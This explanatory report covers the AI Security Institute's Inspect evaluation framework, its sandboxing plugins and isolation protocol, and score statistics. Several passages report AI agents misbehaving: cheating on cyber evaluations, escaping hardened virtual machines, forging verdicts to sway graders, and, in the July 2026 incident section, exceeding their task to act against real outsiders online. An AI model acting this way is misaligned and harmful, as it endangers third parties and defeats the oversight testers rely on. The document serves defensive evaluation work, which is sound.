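The guidance described these requirements as already assumed by existing policy. Some departments had similar rules. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, updated in February 2026, encouraged publication where appropriate and set requirements for doing it securely. The surge in AI-found flaws therefore made the official advice more explicit about maintenance but did not reverse it.

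Government teams have also used AI to look for flaws in their own code, a defensive use that the guidance recommends. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a trial in which they reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login, obtain data or run commands on a government system. Closing the code wouldn't have repaired any of these faults, though supporters of NHS England could cite the result as evidence that public code contains dangerous ones.

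The weakest part of the guidance is its claim that source code usually gives attackers only a small extra advantage. The guidance doesn't measure that advantage and acknowledges that AI may increase it. The claim is most convincing for code that has been public for years, because attackers may already have copies, and less convincing for code a department has never published, especially code that runs a live service holding personal data. Inspect is one of the safer cases because its code has been public since 2024 and doesn't run a live government service.

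Kimmich and John, whose brief makes OpenUK's case for openness, add that a closure justified by one restricted model won't stay useful for long. They cite the institute's July 2026 finding that the leading models anyone can download were only four or five months behind the most advanced closed ones in hacking ability. They also see a practical weakness in the government's position, because NHS England operates with considerable independence and the Government Digital Service enforces its cross-government standards inconsistently. A future head of the institute could probably close its repositories without much resistance from central government, though existing copies would remain.

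### What went with lasting uptake

The best-supported condition is many years of paid maintenance. NSA staff worked on SELinux long before it became a standard part of commercial products, and the agency kept releasing new versions of Ghidra after the publicity had faded. Employers paid all of Accumulo's first developers to work on it. An agency that publishes software and then reassigns its engineers shouldn't expect the public to maintain it.

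The most popular tools also solved a problem that many people already had. Ghidra gave analysts a free alternative to expensive software, while CyberChef worked as soon as they opened a web page. Gaffer and Dioptra served narrower groups and took more effort to learn. Users could inspect the code and run it privately, which helped the security agencies overcome distrust, but these advantages weren't enough to make a tool popular, because the less popular tools had them too.

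It is less clear that an agency has to share control. The NSA had to share control of SELinux because the kernel belonged to somebody else, and it chose to share control of Accumulo. But the NSA still controls Ghidra and GCHQ still controls CyberChef, and both tools have done very well. The licence doesn't seem to have decided the outcome either. SELinux succeeded under the GPL, although this was easier because Linux companies had already accepted that licence.

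Eight releases are too few to show that any of these conditions causes success. They are also mostly tools that became well known, whereas the NSA alone has published dozens of projects, many of them obscure. A fair comparison would include failures and check whether they lacked these conditions. Uptake is hard to compare too, because a million downloads, 43 developers and 60 member organisations measure different kinds of success. The AI testing tools are too new for anyone to know whether they will last as long as SELinux. Still, the older cases suggest that an agency planning a release should know who will pay the maintainers in five years' time.

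## Building an evaluation in Inspect and in earlier frameworks

Inspect takes more effort to use than CyberChef because each new test requires a short Python program. The false-belief example in an older version of the AI Security Institute's documentation shows how short that program can be.

### The test items

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether a person understands that someone else can believe something false. The example turns this into a table with two columns, `input` for the question and `target` for the right answer. In the row about Hannah's sweater, Noah leaves the patio before she takes the sweater out of the bucket, and the target is "pantry". In another row, Jackson leaves the hall, and Chloe then moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning, and the target is "bathtub".

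Neither row tests a false belief. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so she knows where it is, and the question about the boots only requires memory. A false-belief question would ask where Noah will look, and the right answer would be the bucket. The rows could still be useful as controls, because a model that gets them wrong is probably having trouble following the story. But somebody who saw only a high score on a task named `theory_of_mind` wouldn't know which kinds of question the model had answered. Inspect runs whatever rows it receives, so the task's author has to check them.

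### The program line by line

The program first imports the parts it needs from Inspect. The next line, `@task`, marks the function below it as an evaluation so that Inspect can find it in the file and run it by name. That function returns a Task, which holds the dataset, the solver and the scorer.

The dataset line loads one of the small example tables that come with Inspect. A real test would more often read a file or download a dataset from Hugging Face.

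The solver line lists three steps. Inspect passes a record called the TaskState from each step to the next, containing the conversation so far and the model's latest output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* explains what each step does to it:

- `chain_of_thought` rewrites the question to ask for step-by-step reasoning, with the final answer on a line by itself. It doesn't contact the model.
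- `generate` sends the conversation to the model and adds the reply.
- `self_critique` sends the question and the answer to a model for criticism, adds the criticism to the conversation, and asks the tested model for a better answer. The tested model criticises itself unless the author names another.

The standard instructions for the critique include the rule that a good answer never refuses. The rule is harmless for a question about a sweater, but in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it would push the model towards complying. An author who reuses the critique step in such a test has to replace the instructions.

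The last line sets `model_graded_fact` as the scorer. It sends a grader model the question, the answer and the target, with instructions to judge whether the answer contains the right fact. Each row takes four model calls: the first answer, the critique, the revised answer and the grade. A thousand rows would take 4,000 calls, even though the program is only about 20 lines long.

### Who grades the answers

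If nobody names a grader, the tested model grades its own answers. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) found that the choice of grader can change which model ranks first. Six open models wrote clinical notes from 120 doctor-patient conversations, and three of the six also served as judges. Qwen3 14B ranked its own notes first under both sets of grading instructions, while Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own last both times. Self-grading doesn't always favor the tested model, but it is a poor default for results intended for publication. A tester can name a different grader in the command that starts the run, or set the scorer to stop with an error if nobody has named one.

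A model might also try to influence its grader, for example by ending its answer with a fake verdict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes several precautions. Inspect takes only the last verdict in the grader's reply, and it puts markers with a random eight-character code around each part of the grading request. It creates the code after the tested model has answered, so the model can't forge a matching marker. Because the code makes every grading request slightly different, grading the same saved answers again may not give exactly the same grades.

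When the grader's reply contains no readable verdict, Inspect leaves the row out of the average instead of marking it wrong, so a tester should check how many rows the final score covers.

### Running the test and reading the log

The tester saves the program as `theory.py`, installs Inspect and the model company's Python package, and stores an access key. The command `inspect eval theory.py --model openai/gpt-4` then runs the whole test. Adding `--limit 10` runs only the first ten rows, so the tester can catch mistakes before the full run.

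Inspect writes a log to a folder named `logs`. According to Husain's notes on Allaire's lecture, the log includes the solver's steps, every row with its input, output and score, the overall results, the number of tokens used and any errors. It also records the version of Inspect, which helps when a later version gives a different score. The command `inspect view` opens the log in a web browser, where the tester can click a row to read the whole conversation. Another command turns the results into a website that people can read without installing Inspect.

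Anyone who doubts a grade can therefore look up the answer behind it. In the sweater example, a tester could see whether the self-critique made a correct first answer worse, which the final score alone wouldn't show.

### Turning it into an agent task

The tutorial in the AI Security Institute's current documentation uses a capture-the-flag challenge for its agent example, because finding a sweater in a story doesn't require any tools. The program has the same structure as before, but the dataset supplies the instructions and the files to copy into the sandbox, and a built-in agent called `react` replaces the three solver steps. A simple text match replaces the model grader. Two further settings specify the sandbox and limit the run to 30 messages.

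The agent gets two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. A tool is an ordinary Python function with a description of what it does and what input it needs. Inspect sends these descriptions to the model, which can reply by requesting a tool. Inspect then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. By default it cuts the result off at 16 kilobytes, so an agent that prints a longer file receives only part of it.

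Each command normally uses two messages, the agent's request and the result, so a limit of 30 messages allows about 14 commands. The tester can also limit tokens, money or time. One kind of time limit counts only time spent on useful work, so an agent doesn't lose time when a model company's servers are busy.

Some actions are too risky to run without a check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes an approval mode in which Inspect pauses before running a tool until a person or an automatic rule makes a decision. The person or rule can approve the request, change it, reject it, pass it to the next reviewer or end the attempt. For example, a rule could allow harmless commands such as listing files and send everything else to a person. If approval is on and no rule covers a request, Inspect rejects it. A person can't realistically check every command in a run with hundreds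 of attempts, so large tests have to rely mostly on automatic rules.

### Using agents written elsewhere

Many testers want to measure a coding agent that people already use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, instead of Inspect's own agent. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package makes both available as solvers. It uses a bridge that intercepts the agent's requests to its usual model provider and sends them to the model under test.

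The bridge comes in two versions. One runs the outside agent in the same process as Inspect, with access to the tester's own files and network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* warns against using this version with models that might act against the tester. The other runs the agent inside the sandbox. It blocks certain tools, including web search and code execution on the AI company's servers, unless the tester allows them, because they could give the agent internet access even if the sandbox had no connection. Inspect logs a warning when it blocks a tool, because otherwise it would look as if the agent had not tried to use it.

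A bridged agent may not behave exactly like the product. By default, the bridge ignores the agent's own settings, such as randomness and reply length, because the agent's makers chose them for a different model. Claude Code also sends some background work to a smaller model, but in Inspect the tested model does that work too unless the tester arranges otherwise. A Claude Code score in Inspect is therefore only approximate evidence of how the product would perform for customers.

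Approval is also weaker with outside agents. Inspect can review a request before the agent receives it, but the agent runs its own tools, so the log shows that Inspect permitted an action but not whether the action took place. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls several tools. The approver sees the script but doesn't separately review the script's calls to tools on the tester's computer. Those calls work only if the tester has switched off one of the bridge's checks.

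### Putting a person in the agent's place

An agent's pass rate of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. Inspect can put a person in the agent's place, using the same dataset, sandbox and scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Human Agent* explains that the person logs in to the sandbox, reads the instructions and works in a normal terminal. They type `task submit` with an answer when they finish and can pause the clock for breaks. Inspect records the terminal session by default so testers can later see how the person solved the problem.

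The human mode works only if a person could solve the task on a Linux computer and the dataset contains the full instructions. Many evaluations fail the second condition because part of their instructions is in the solver, which the human mode replaces. The developers had to change the capture-the-flag test for this reason. The comparison between people and agents also isn't quite equal, since a person may use a web browser outside the sandbox while the agent has no internet access.

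### Why the parts are interchangeable

A human can replace an agent because every solver receives the TaskState, works on it and returns it. Inspect handles solvers the same way whether they make one model call, run an agent for six hours or wait for a person to type. A scorer receives the finished TaskState and the target and returns a score, so it doesn't depend on how the solver worked.

This lets testers try several ways of getting the best out of a model without rewriting the test. They can choose a different solver from the command line, for example to compare a basic agent with one that gets five attempts. They can change the scorer only in code, which is a sensible restriction because a different scorer changes what counts as success. An author can also define setup steps that run with every solver.

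In practice the parts are less independent than this suggests. The solver for multiple-choice questions needs a matching scorer. In another tutorial example, which tests mathematics, the scorer looks for a line beginning "ANSWER:", so it would fail a correct solution from a solver that didn't ask for one. In *AI Safety Institute’s Inspect hello world example for AI evals*, written soon after the release, a newcomer to evaluations found Inspect easy to use and liked how much repetitive code it removed, but questioned whether the scorer should be independent of the plan, as Inspect then called the solver. Because a scorer can depend on the solver, a tester who swaps a solver should read some of the graded answers before trusting the new score.

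The choice of scorer can matter more than anything else in the program. In Dejl and Pearson's clinical test, a measure that counts shared words ranked Llama 3.1 8B first, while a measure based on answering questions about the notes put Gemma 3 27B ahead. To find out which measures to trust, they made some notes worse and checked whether the scores fell. The model judges' scores tracked the damage closely, with average correlations above 0.9, but the best word-counting measure reached only 0.32. Inspect makes it easy to replace one scorer with another, but the tester still has to work out which one is right.

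### One interface for many models

Model providers use different request formats. Inspect has its own common format and separate code for each provider that translates to and from it, so a test's author writes only for the common format. Adding a provider mainly means writing one function that takes the conversation, the available tools and the settings, and returns the model's reply.

The models' services differ even behind the common interface. Only some accept a random seed, which helps to reproduce results. When an OpenAI model is reasoning, Inspect drops the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, and logs a warning. Two models can therefore run under different conditions even when the tester types the same command.

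Mistakes in the translation can also look like weaknesses in a model. The AI Security Institute's changelog for 19 October 2026 lists a fix for a fault that made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool requests after it had received the result. In a test with a message limit, that fault could have used up the agent's messages and lowered its score.

### Running many items at once

Most of a run is spent waiting for replies, so Inspect starts other work in the meantime. According to Husain's notes, this lets a single computer run dozens of evaluations together. By default, Inspect keeps up to ten requests open with a provider and runs at most two sandboxes per processor. A custom solver also has to let other work continue while it waits, because one that stops for a slow website can hold up everything else.

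Long runs often fail partway because of network errors or limits on how fast a model provider will accept requests. Inspect can group several tests into a set, retry any that fail, and keep the items already completed. If the whole run stops, the tester can resume it by entering the same command again.

Running requests in parallel can cause bugs. One, fixed on 6 October 2026, affected Hugging Face models run on testers' own machines. When requests for different models or settings arrived together, Inspect used the first request's model and settings for all of them, so somebody comparing two models could have received answers from only one. Such faults are hard to notice because the run finishes normally and the scores look plausible, so it's worth running a few items one at a time and comparing the answers with those from the parallel run.

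### How outside packages extend Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Extensions* lists five things that an outside package can add to Inspect: model providers, sandboxes, rules for approving tool requests, places to store files, and hooks, which run code in response to events during a test. A package registers its additions through a standard Python feature, and Inspect finds them once the user has installed the package. Nobody has to change Inspect or ask its developers for permission. An organisation can also require a particular hook, such as one that copies every result to the organisation's own records, and Inspect won't start without it.

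Researchers have built whole tools on top of Inspect. EvalSense, the software behind the clinical test, uses Inspect's connections to model providers, its agent features and its logs, and adds a guide to choosing scoring methods. Pearson works at NHS England, as Dejl did when they built it. Other programmers have copied Inspect's design. A package from the tidyverse, a collection of tools for the R programming language, also divides an evaluation into dataset, solver and scorer, and opens its results in Inspect's log viewer.

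Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used Inspect to build a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. They chose it for its logs, standard prompts and interface for following runs. Their results show that a well-programmed evaluation can still run a badly written test. Inspect's tutorial uses a commonsense test called HellaSwag, and according to the toolkit, every HellaSwag question broke at least two of 19 rules for writing good questions. The exact figure is uncertain, because even the best model judges agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time on such errors.

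### How other frameworks compare

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, Stanford's HELM and OpenAI Evals are older than Inspect. Harbor is newer, and its makers designed it specifically for agents.

| Framework | Unit of work | Agent support | Isolation | Logging | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A Python task with a dataset, solver and scorer | Built-in agents and a bridge to outside ones | Docker built in, other sandboxes through add-ons | Full record of every item, with a viewer | Separate Python packages |
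| LM Evaluation Harness | A task, usually a settings file naming the data, prompt and metric | Little, as most tasks need one reply | No general sandbox | Scores, with individual replies on request | New task files and model connections |
| HELM | A run combining a scenario, a way of prompting and several metrics | Little, as most tests use single requests | No general sandbox | Prompts, replies and scores, with a web viewer | New scenarios, models and metrics in Python |
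| OpenAI Evals | A registry entry linking test items to a grading method | Later additions for tests with several steps | Left to each test | A file of events for each run | New registry entries, or Python for unusual tests |
| Harbor | A folder with instructions, an environment, tests and a reference solution | Its main purpose, including existing coding agents | A container for each attempt | The agent's actions and the test results | New task folders, agents and environments |

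EleutherAI built its harness to compare language models on academic benchmarks, including models that can continue a text but haven't learned to follow instructions. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and pick the likeliest. Inspect's standard solver has the model write a letter instead. A partly trained model may give the right answer the highest probability without being able to write "B" in the correct form, so the harness is still the better choice for researchers who test their own models during training. Scoring by probability requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models. In 2026 Dejl and Pearson still listed the harness among the main open-source toolkits, but described it as mostly a tool for standard benchmarks.

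Stanford researchers launched HELM in 2022 because published results for different models were hard to compare. They ran 30 models under the same conditions and measured qualities such as fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy. HELM is still better than Inspect for anyone who wants a broad, ready-made comparison, because its team has already chosen the tests and published the results, whereas Inspect leaves the choice of tests to the tester. HELM's influence now probably comes more from its public rankings and its approach to measurement than from its use in building new agent tests.

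OpenAI released Evals with GPT-4 in March 2023 and invited the public to submit tests that exposed its models' failures. A contributor could write a simple test as a list of questions and a few settings, without any programming. This is still easier than writing an Inspect program, at least for basic questions put to an OpenAI model. OpenAI later added solvers, which separate the test from the way a model attempts it, much as Inspect does. Dejl and Pearson mention neither OpenAI Evals nor HELM in their discussion of existing toolkits. One short survey is weak evidence that the two frameworks are in decline, but a team starting an agent test in 2026 has little reason to choose either.

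Harbor is the strongest alternative to Inspect for testing agents. The Terminal-Bench team, which maintains a popular set of command-line tasks, released it in late 2025. A Harbor task is a folder of ordinary files, so task authors don't have to learn a framework's Python functions, and AI companies can use the same folder to both train and test a model. Each task can include a reference solution. Running it first shows whether the task is possible before anyone pays for a model to attempt it. Inspect doesn't require authors to supply a reference solution, so broken tasks are easier to miss.

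Testers can run Harbor tasks inside Inspect using a package described in Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers*. The package supplies a standard agent with shell and Python tools, and testers can replace this agent with Claude Code or their own. They can also run the reference solution in place of a model. This lets them use Inspect's logs and model connections with Harbor tasks, but it adds another layer of software that could go wrong.

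### What the design costs

When Apollo Research announced its move to Inspect, it complained about the framework's type safety. Python programmers can declare the type of each value, and a type checker can then find many mistakes before the code runs. Inspect's developers do this, but some of the places where Inspect stores data, including the metadata for each test item, accept values of any type. If a solver saves a value as `attempts` and the scorer looks for `attempt`, the mistake may appear only after the tester has paid for hours of model calls.

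As a partial remedy, the developers let authors put a typed layer on top of the loose storage. That layer has had faults, including one that made it skip its checks, which the developers fixed in October 2026. Stricter rules throughout would catch more mistakes, but would make it slower to write a quick experiment or connect somebody else's agent.

Inspect is hard to learn because it supports so many kinds of test. The full documentation runs to about 185,000 tokens, and the institute recommends giving it to a language model for help. Allaire has tried to limit Inspect's scope, telling Husain's class that its tools were for evaluations and that he didn't want to steer people towards using them in other software.

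The many ways of changing a setting can confuse experienced users too. A test's author might set the temperature to 0.5 in the program, but a different temperature in the tester's settings file, in the same folder or one above it, overrides that choice. A setting typed in the command overrides both. Settings files are convenient for a team that wants the same settings everywhere, but they also mean that two people can run identical programs under different conditions without realising it. If their scores differ, they should first compare the settings in their logs.

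Inspect's flexibility has also created security problems. A log records which scorer graded the run, and until a fix on 31 October 2026, Inspect could load a file named in the log when someone regraded the answers. Opening the way to malicious logs, this might have allowed unwanted code to run on that person's computer. The fix is safer but less convenient for people who relied on Inspect to find their own scorers automatically.

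The framework also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), a package listing from May, still labelled it a beta, meaning its developers didn't consider it finished. By the end of October, the developers had reached version 0.3.287. Four releases between 15 and 28 October contained changes that could break existing programs. The developers moved some basic parts of Inspect into a new package on 6 October and removed that package eight days later.

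One of the October changes tightened the rules on who may read files in a sandbox. It also meant that some human test sessions would lose their terminal recordings until the makers of other sandboxes updated their software. A team that upgraded halfway through a study could have ended up with recordings for only some participants. It's safer to use one version for the whole study, unless a security fix is too important to postpone.

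## Running AI agents in isolated environments

Inspect sends an agent's commands to a sandbox rather than running them on the tester's own machine, because that machine usually holds access keys and private test questions and is connected to the rest of the organisation's network. Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and calls the model from there, so only the actions that the model requests take place inside.

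### One tool call from start to finish

*Sandboxing*, part of the AI Security Institute's current documentation for Inspect, gives a small example in which the model has to say whether the current directory contains a file named `bar.txt`. The right answer is "Yes". The model has one tool, `list_files`, which lists the contents of a directory.

1. Inspect creates a new Docker container (a lightweight sandbox) for this test item and copies `bar.txt` into it.
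2. Inspect sends the model the question and a description of the tool.
3. The model replies with a request to run `list_files` on the current directory. At this point the request is only text, and nothing has happened in the container.
4. Inspect runs the tool's Python function on the tester's machine. The function sends the command `ls` to the container.
5. The container runs `ls` and returns the output, along with whether the command succeeded.
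6. Inspect adds the list of files to the conversation and calls the model again.
7. The model answers, the scorer looks for "Yes" in the answer, and Inspect removes the container.

Every item gets its own container, so one attempt can't leave files behind for the next.

If the model tries to list a directory that doesn't exist, `ls` fails and the model receives the error message, so it can try again. If the connection to the container breaks, Inspect marks the item as an error without passing the failure on to the model, because the infrastructure caused it.

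Timeouts can be harder to classify because either the agent's program ran for too long or the sandbox stopped responding. *Sandboxes*, the AI Security Institute's guide for programmers who write new types of sandbox, defines separate labels for the two cases, but not every sandbox supplies them. A scorer that treats all timeouts as wrong answers will sometimes penalise a model for a broken sandbox.

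By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output, and they report success even when they discard the rest. A tool that needs all of a longer output should save it to a file and read the file.

### What the separation protects

The container in this example doesn't need an internet connection, because Inspect contacts the model from outside. The model's access key and the log also stay outside, so an agent confined to the container can't steal the key or rewrite the record of what it did. The agent can't reach the scorer's code either, but some scorers check files in the sandbox, which the agent may have changed.

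Another reason for the design, according to the AI Security Institute, is that testers can change an agent's permissions or move to a more secure sandbox without rebuilding everything else. They will need to make such changes as models become more capable.

Adding `sandbox="docker"` to a task probably protects the tester's machine less than many users assume. Each tool is still a Python function that runs on that machine, and only the work it passes to the sandbox runs in the container. If a tool runs the model's code directly, that code runs on the same machine as the access keys. Inspect's own `bash` and `python` tools use the sandbox correctly, so the danger is mainly in custom tools.

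An agent in a container with no network connection can still search the web if the tester has given it Inspect's web search tool, because that tool works from outside the container. Inspect's `local` option runs everything in the tester's own file system instead of a separate sandbox, so it is suitable only when Inspect is already running inside another sandbox.

The AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that agents might one day try to reach Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and that it was working on countermeasures. Isolation also doesn't keep a test anonymous. In April 2026 the institute reported that a sandboxed agent had identified the organisation running it.

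### The three plugins

The institute released its toolkit on 7 August 2025, after finding existing sandboxes for AI agents too limited. Some could run Python code safely, for example, but didn't let the agent use files or the internet. The toolkit combined three plugins with a written protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs.

| Plugin | Type of isolation | Main cost | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
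| Docker Compose | Containers, usually on one machine | Little to set up, but the weakest barrier of the three | 2024, as part of Inspect |
| Kubernetes | Containers across many machines | A cluster of computers and engineers to run it | August 2025 at the latest |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | A dedicated server, more memory and slower starts | August 2025 at the latest |

Docker containers have their own files and processes, but they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer they run on. Docker Compose lets an author describe several containers in one file, such as an attacker's computer and its target. Docker is the easiest way to start because it works on a laptop. Its main weakness is the shared kernel, since a flaw there can expose the whole machine.

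Inspect checks that Docker has the required features but doesn't check for the latest security updates, which are the tester's responsibility. The institute also warns testers not to rely on limiting the agent's account rights, because a capable model may gain full control of its container.

If an evaluation has no Docker Compose file, Inspect generates one that blocks all network access. A custom file replaces Inspect's settings completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. Somebody who writes a file just to give the container more memory can therefore put the agent online by accident. Adding the line `network_mode: none` prevents this. Containers that need to communicate with each other can use an internal network, which doesn't connect them to the internet.

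By default, Inspect stops Docker containers from writing to shared folders on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, unless the evaluation's author turns on a setting whose name begins with "unsafe". The check covers only shared folders, so a container with special privileges could still reach the host in other ways.

Kubernetes manages containers across a group of computers called a cluster. The institute's plugin starts and stops containers as demand changes, so it suits large test runs and simulations with many machines. Spreading containers over a cluster doesn't make each one harder to escape. Administrators can add software such as gVisor, which puts another layer between the container and the kernel, but this slows some programs.

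Proxmox runs virtual machines, which simulate whole computers. Each has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over a virtual machine's operating system still has to get past the virtualisation software to reach the host. The institute recommends the Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations. Unlike the other two, it doesn't accept Docker's configuration files, so a team that moves a test from Docker has to rebuild the test's machines.

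The AI Security Institute called this isolation "strong" in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In March 2026 the institute released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. In October OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) that agents it had assigned to test its defences had escaped from hardened virtual machines. A virtual machine is still safer than an ordinary container, but testers shouldn't keep anything valuable on the same host.

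The toolkit announced in August 2025 included older code. An early edition of the AI Security Institute's documentation already recommended sandboxing, under the name "Tool Environments". The Kubernetes and Proxmox plugins may also have been public before the announcement, since the institute said at the time that it had already helped other testers adopt its open-source sandboxes.

The AI Security Institute's list of add-ons, *Inspect Extensions*, now includes more sandboxes. One from the institute uses virtual machines rented from Amazon, and outside programmers have contributed others, including one for Podman, an alternative to Docker. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects to two commercial cloud services and keeps the original design, running Inspect on the tester's computer and the agent's actions in the cloud. With these services, a small team doesn't need to run its own cluster,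 but it must trust another company with its test material.

### Choosing how much isolation a test needs

The protocol describes isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping or damaging the computer underneath.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

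The institute intends the protocol to help the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the risk decide on each test together. They might choose the following settings for three common kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz of factual questions | No tools | No sandbox needed | None for the model |
| Coding task | Command line and Python | Docker container with limits on memory and processor use | None, with the necessary software already installed |
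| High-risk cyber task | Command line and a wide range of hacking tools | Virtual machine on a server kept apart from other systems | Only the simulated target network, with any outside access justified separately |

Small changes can move a test to a different row. Adding a web search tool to the quiz lets the model reach the internet, even though it still can't run code. Some coding tests give the model no tools but still need a sandbox, because the scorer runs the model's program to check it.

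The capture-the-flag task in the AI Security Institute's documentation might need only the coding settings, although it looks like a cyber task. A beginner's puzzle like this is much less risky than a simulated company network designed to find the limits of a leading model.

These settings affect the score as well as the risk. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download a missing program, so it may do worse than a human attacker with the same skills. Testers can partly compensate by installing useful software in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need. Testers should report the settings with the score.

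Separating the axes also makes it harder to confuse one kind of protection with another. A virtual machine can keep an agent out of the tester's other systems, but it doesn't protect strangers on the internet if the agent has an open connection.

### The Engineering Playbook

Besides sandboxes, a large testing operation needs computers for researchers to work on, a controlled way to call models and, for the largest open-weight models, a supercomputer to run them. The AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 to explain how it had put these parts together over two years. In its announcement, the institute described five layers.

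| Layer | What it covers | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing and running repeatable tests, including agent tests | Inspect and Inspect Evals |
| Isolate | Matching the sandbox to the risk of the test | The sandboxing plugins |
| Connect | A controlled route to AI companies' models, with records of use and limits on cost | No package named in the announcement |
| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing power, and a way to put finished applications into use | No package named in the announcement |
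| Scale | Running the largest downloadable models on supercomputers | No package named in the announcement |

The Connect layer sends all researchers' model requests through one service, which gives the organisation a record of them and lets it control spending. If 50 researchers each hold their own access keys, nobody can easily see who sent what to which model or how much it cost, a problem that a single tester rarely has. The institute wanted this oversight without slowing researchers down.

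The institute's list of Inspect extensions includes none of its own for Connect, Run or Scale, so a team probably can't download the whole platform. The list does include Hawk, a program by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Hawk runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers and could provide some of the platform's functions. A team building on the institute's design would benefit from checking early which parts it will have to write itself.

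Teams can adopt one layer without the rest. A university group that tests models through commercial services might need only Evaluate and Isolate, while a new government institute would probably need all five eventually. The AI Security Institute called the Playbook a snapshot that it would keep updating, and it soon had reason to revise the advice on isolation.

### The July 2026 incident

According to its index of posts, the AI Security Institute published a post on 7 July 2026 about an exercise in which its engineers used leading AI models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Three weeks later, the institute discovered a serious configuration problem in one of its tests, the hacking challenge in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

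The institute had put the agents in virtual machines, and its incident report found no attempt by them to escape or to attack the institute's other systems. In the protocol's terms, the host was well protected but the network was open.

The institute was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. It deliberately gave the agents full internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. With the AI companies' permission, it also switched off their filters against hacking to find out what the models could do. These settings were standard in its cyber tests. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so agents in the cyber tests had the most freedom online.

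Other parts of the configuration were mistakes. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This only partly explains the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed. The instructions also didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute said it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed such a rule.

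The institute had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time. The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July. On 28 July, the security team spotted unusual outgoing traffic through general monitoring, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

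This account comes largely from the institute, which had an interest in showing that its sandbox had held. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* lists the same causes but relies on the institute's findings. The institute said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still deciding what it would cover.

The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Agents that cheat on a test are already looking for routes its designers didn't intend. A team that classifies a test on the three axes should therefore reclassify it for each new generation of models, even if the test hasn't changed.

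### What the institute changed

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing that week. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped with the work. The institute said it had made the three changes it promised in August.

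First, staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which cyber tests previously had by default. The institute had promised controls that would let a test keep the connections it needs for realism while blocking others. Blocking selectively is harder than switching the network off, because a website that agents need for downloading tools may also let them contact strangers.

The institute also promised monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions during a test. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the event would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). However, a monitor that blocks harmless actions will make the agent look less capable. Inspect's approval rules can already reject a request before it runs, but someone still has to write rules that detect unacceptable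 actions.

The remaining change was to test design. The institute said testers should assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, and should limit in advance what it could do if that happened. It also promised extra checks that the instructions are correct and that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These checks probably require the least work of the changes, and they also make the scores more informative, because failure on an impossible task reveals little about a model's ability.

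None of this required a new kind of sandbox, since Inspect's automatically generated Docker settings already blocked the network and the institute had already advised testers in its guidelines to match the sandbox to the test. The incident therefore reflects how the institute used its tools more than the quality of the published code. Other organisations using the same plugins could make the same mistake.

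Australian government guidance published on 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives similar advice to anyone who tests AI models for hacking ability. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends giving agents short-lived access credentials that staff can cancel quickly. It also tells organisations to practise an emergency shutdown. The institute stopped its runs within an hour on a Tuesday morning, with a security team on hand, but a smaller organisation might take much longer outside working hours.

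## Checking what a score means

Suppose a tester gives two models the same 400 questions. Model A answers 280 correctly and model B answers 264, so A leads by 70% to 66%. The lead could be luck, because a different 400 questions of the same kind might have favoured B.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole set, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value.

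### Telling a real lead from noise

When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This is √(0.70 × 0.30/400), or 2.3 percentage points, for model A and 2.4 points for model B. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time.

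The simplest way to compare the models is to combine their standard errors:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = 3.3 points

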